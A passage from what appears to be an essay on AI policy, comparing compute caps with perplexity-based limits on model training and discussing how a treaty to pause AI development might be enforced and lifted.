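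Computing power has the advantage that people outside a company can measure it. A limit on total training operations also covers reinforcement learning, which a limit on perplexity leaves out. However, a METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz thinks perplexity is a much better basis for slowing AI than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from more efficient use of the same hardware. A perplexity score at least reflects better pretraining methods, which a count of operations does not.

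In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman prefers caps on computing power to any ceiling on finished models. If companies stop training more capable models but keep inventing better methods, whoever abandons the limit first, or steals the accumulated methods, can jump far ahead. This is a good argument for limiting the computing power that labs use for research as well as for large training runs. Davidmanheim would go further and stop all training until there are agreed rules.

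Governments could combine the two kinds of limit, using chip tracking to keep training below a fixed limit and tests of ability and monitoring to decide when to raise that limit. MIRI has worked out in detail the enforcement that OpenAI's proposal lacks, but its treaty would benefit from concrete milestones like those Pachocki wants. The main obstacle is political. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the will to adopt their treaty doesn't exist, and estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

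Any of these limits would also need a rule for when to lift it. OpenAI would lift its limit once developers had demonstrated adequate safeguards. MIRI would keep its limit until the world could build superintelligence safely, which it thinks could take decades. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows, or will soon learn, how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, even if it is.
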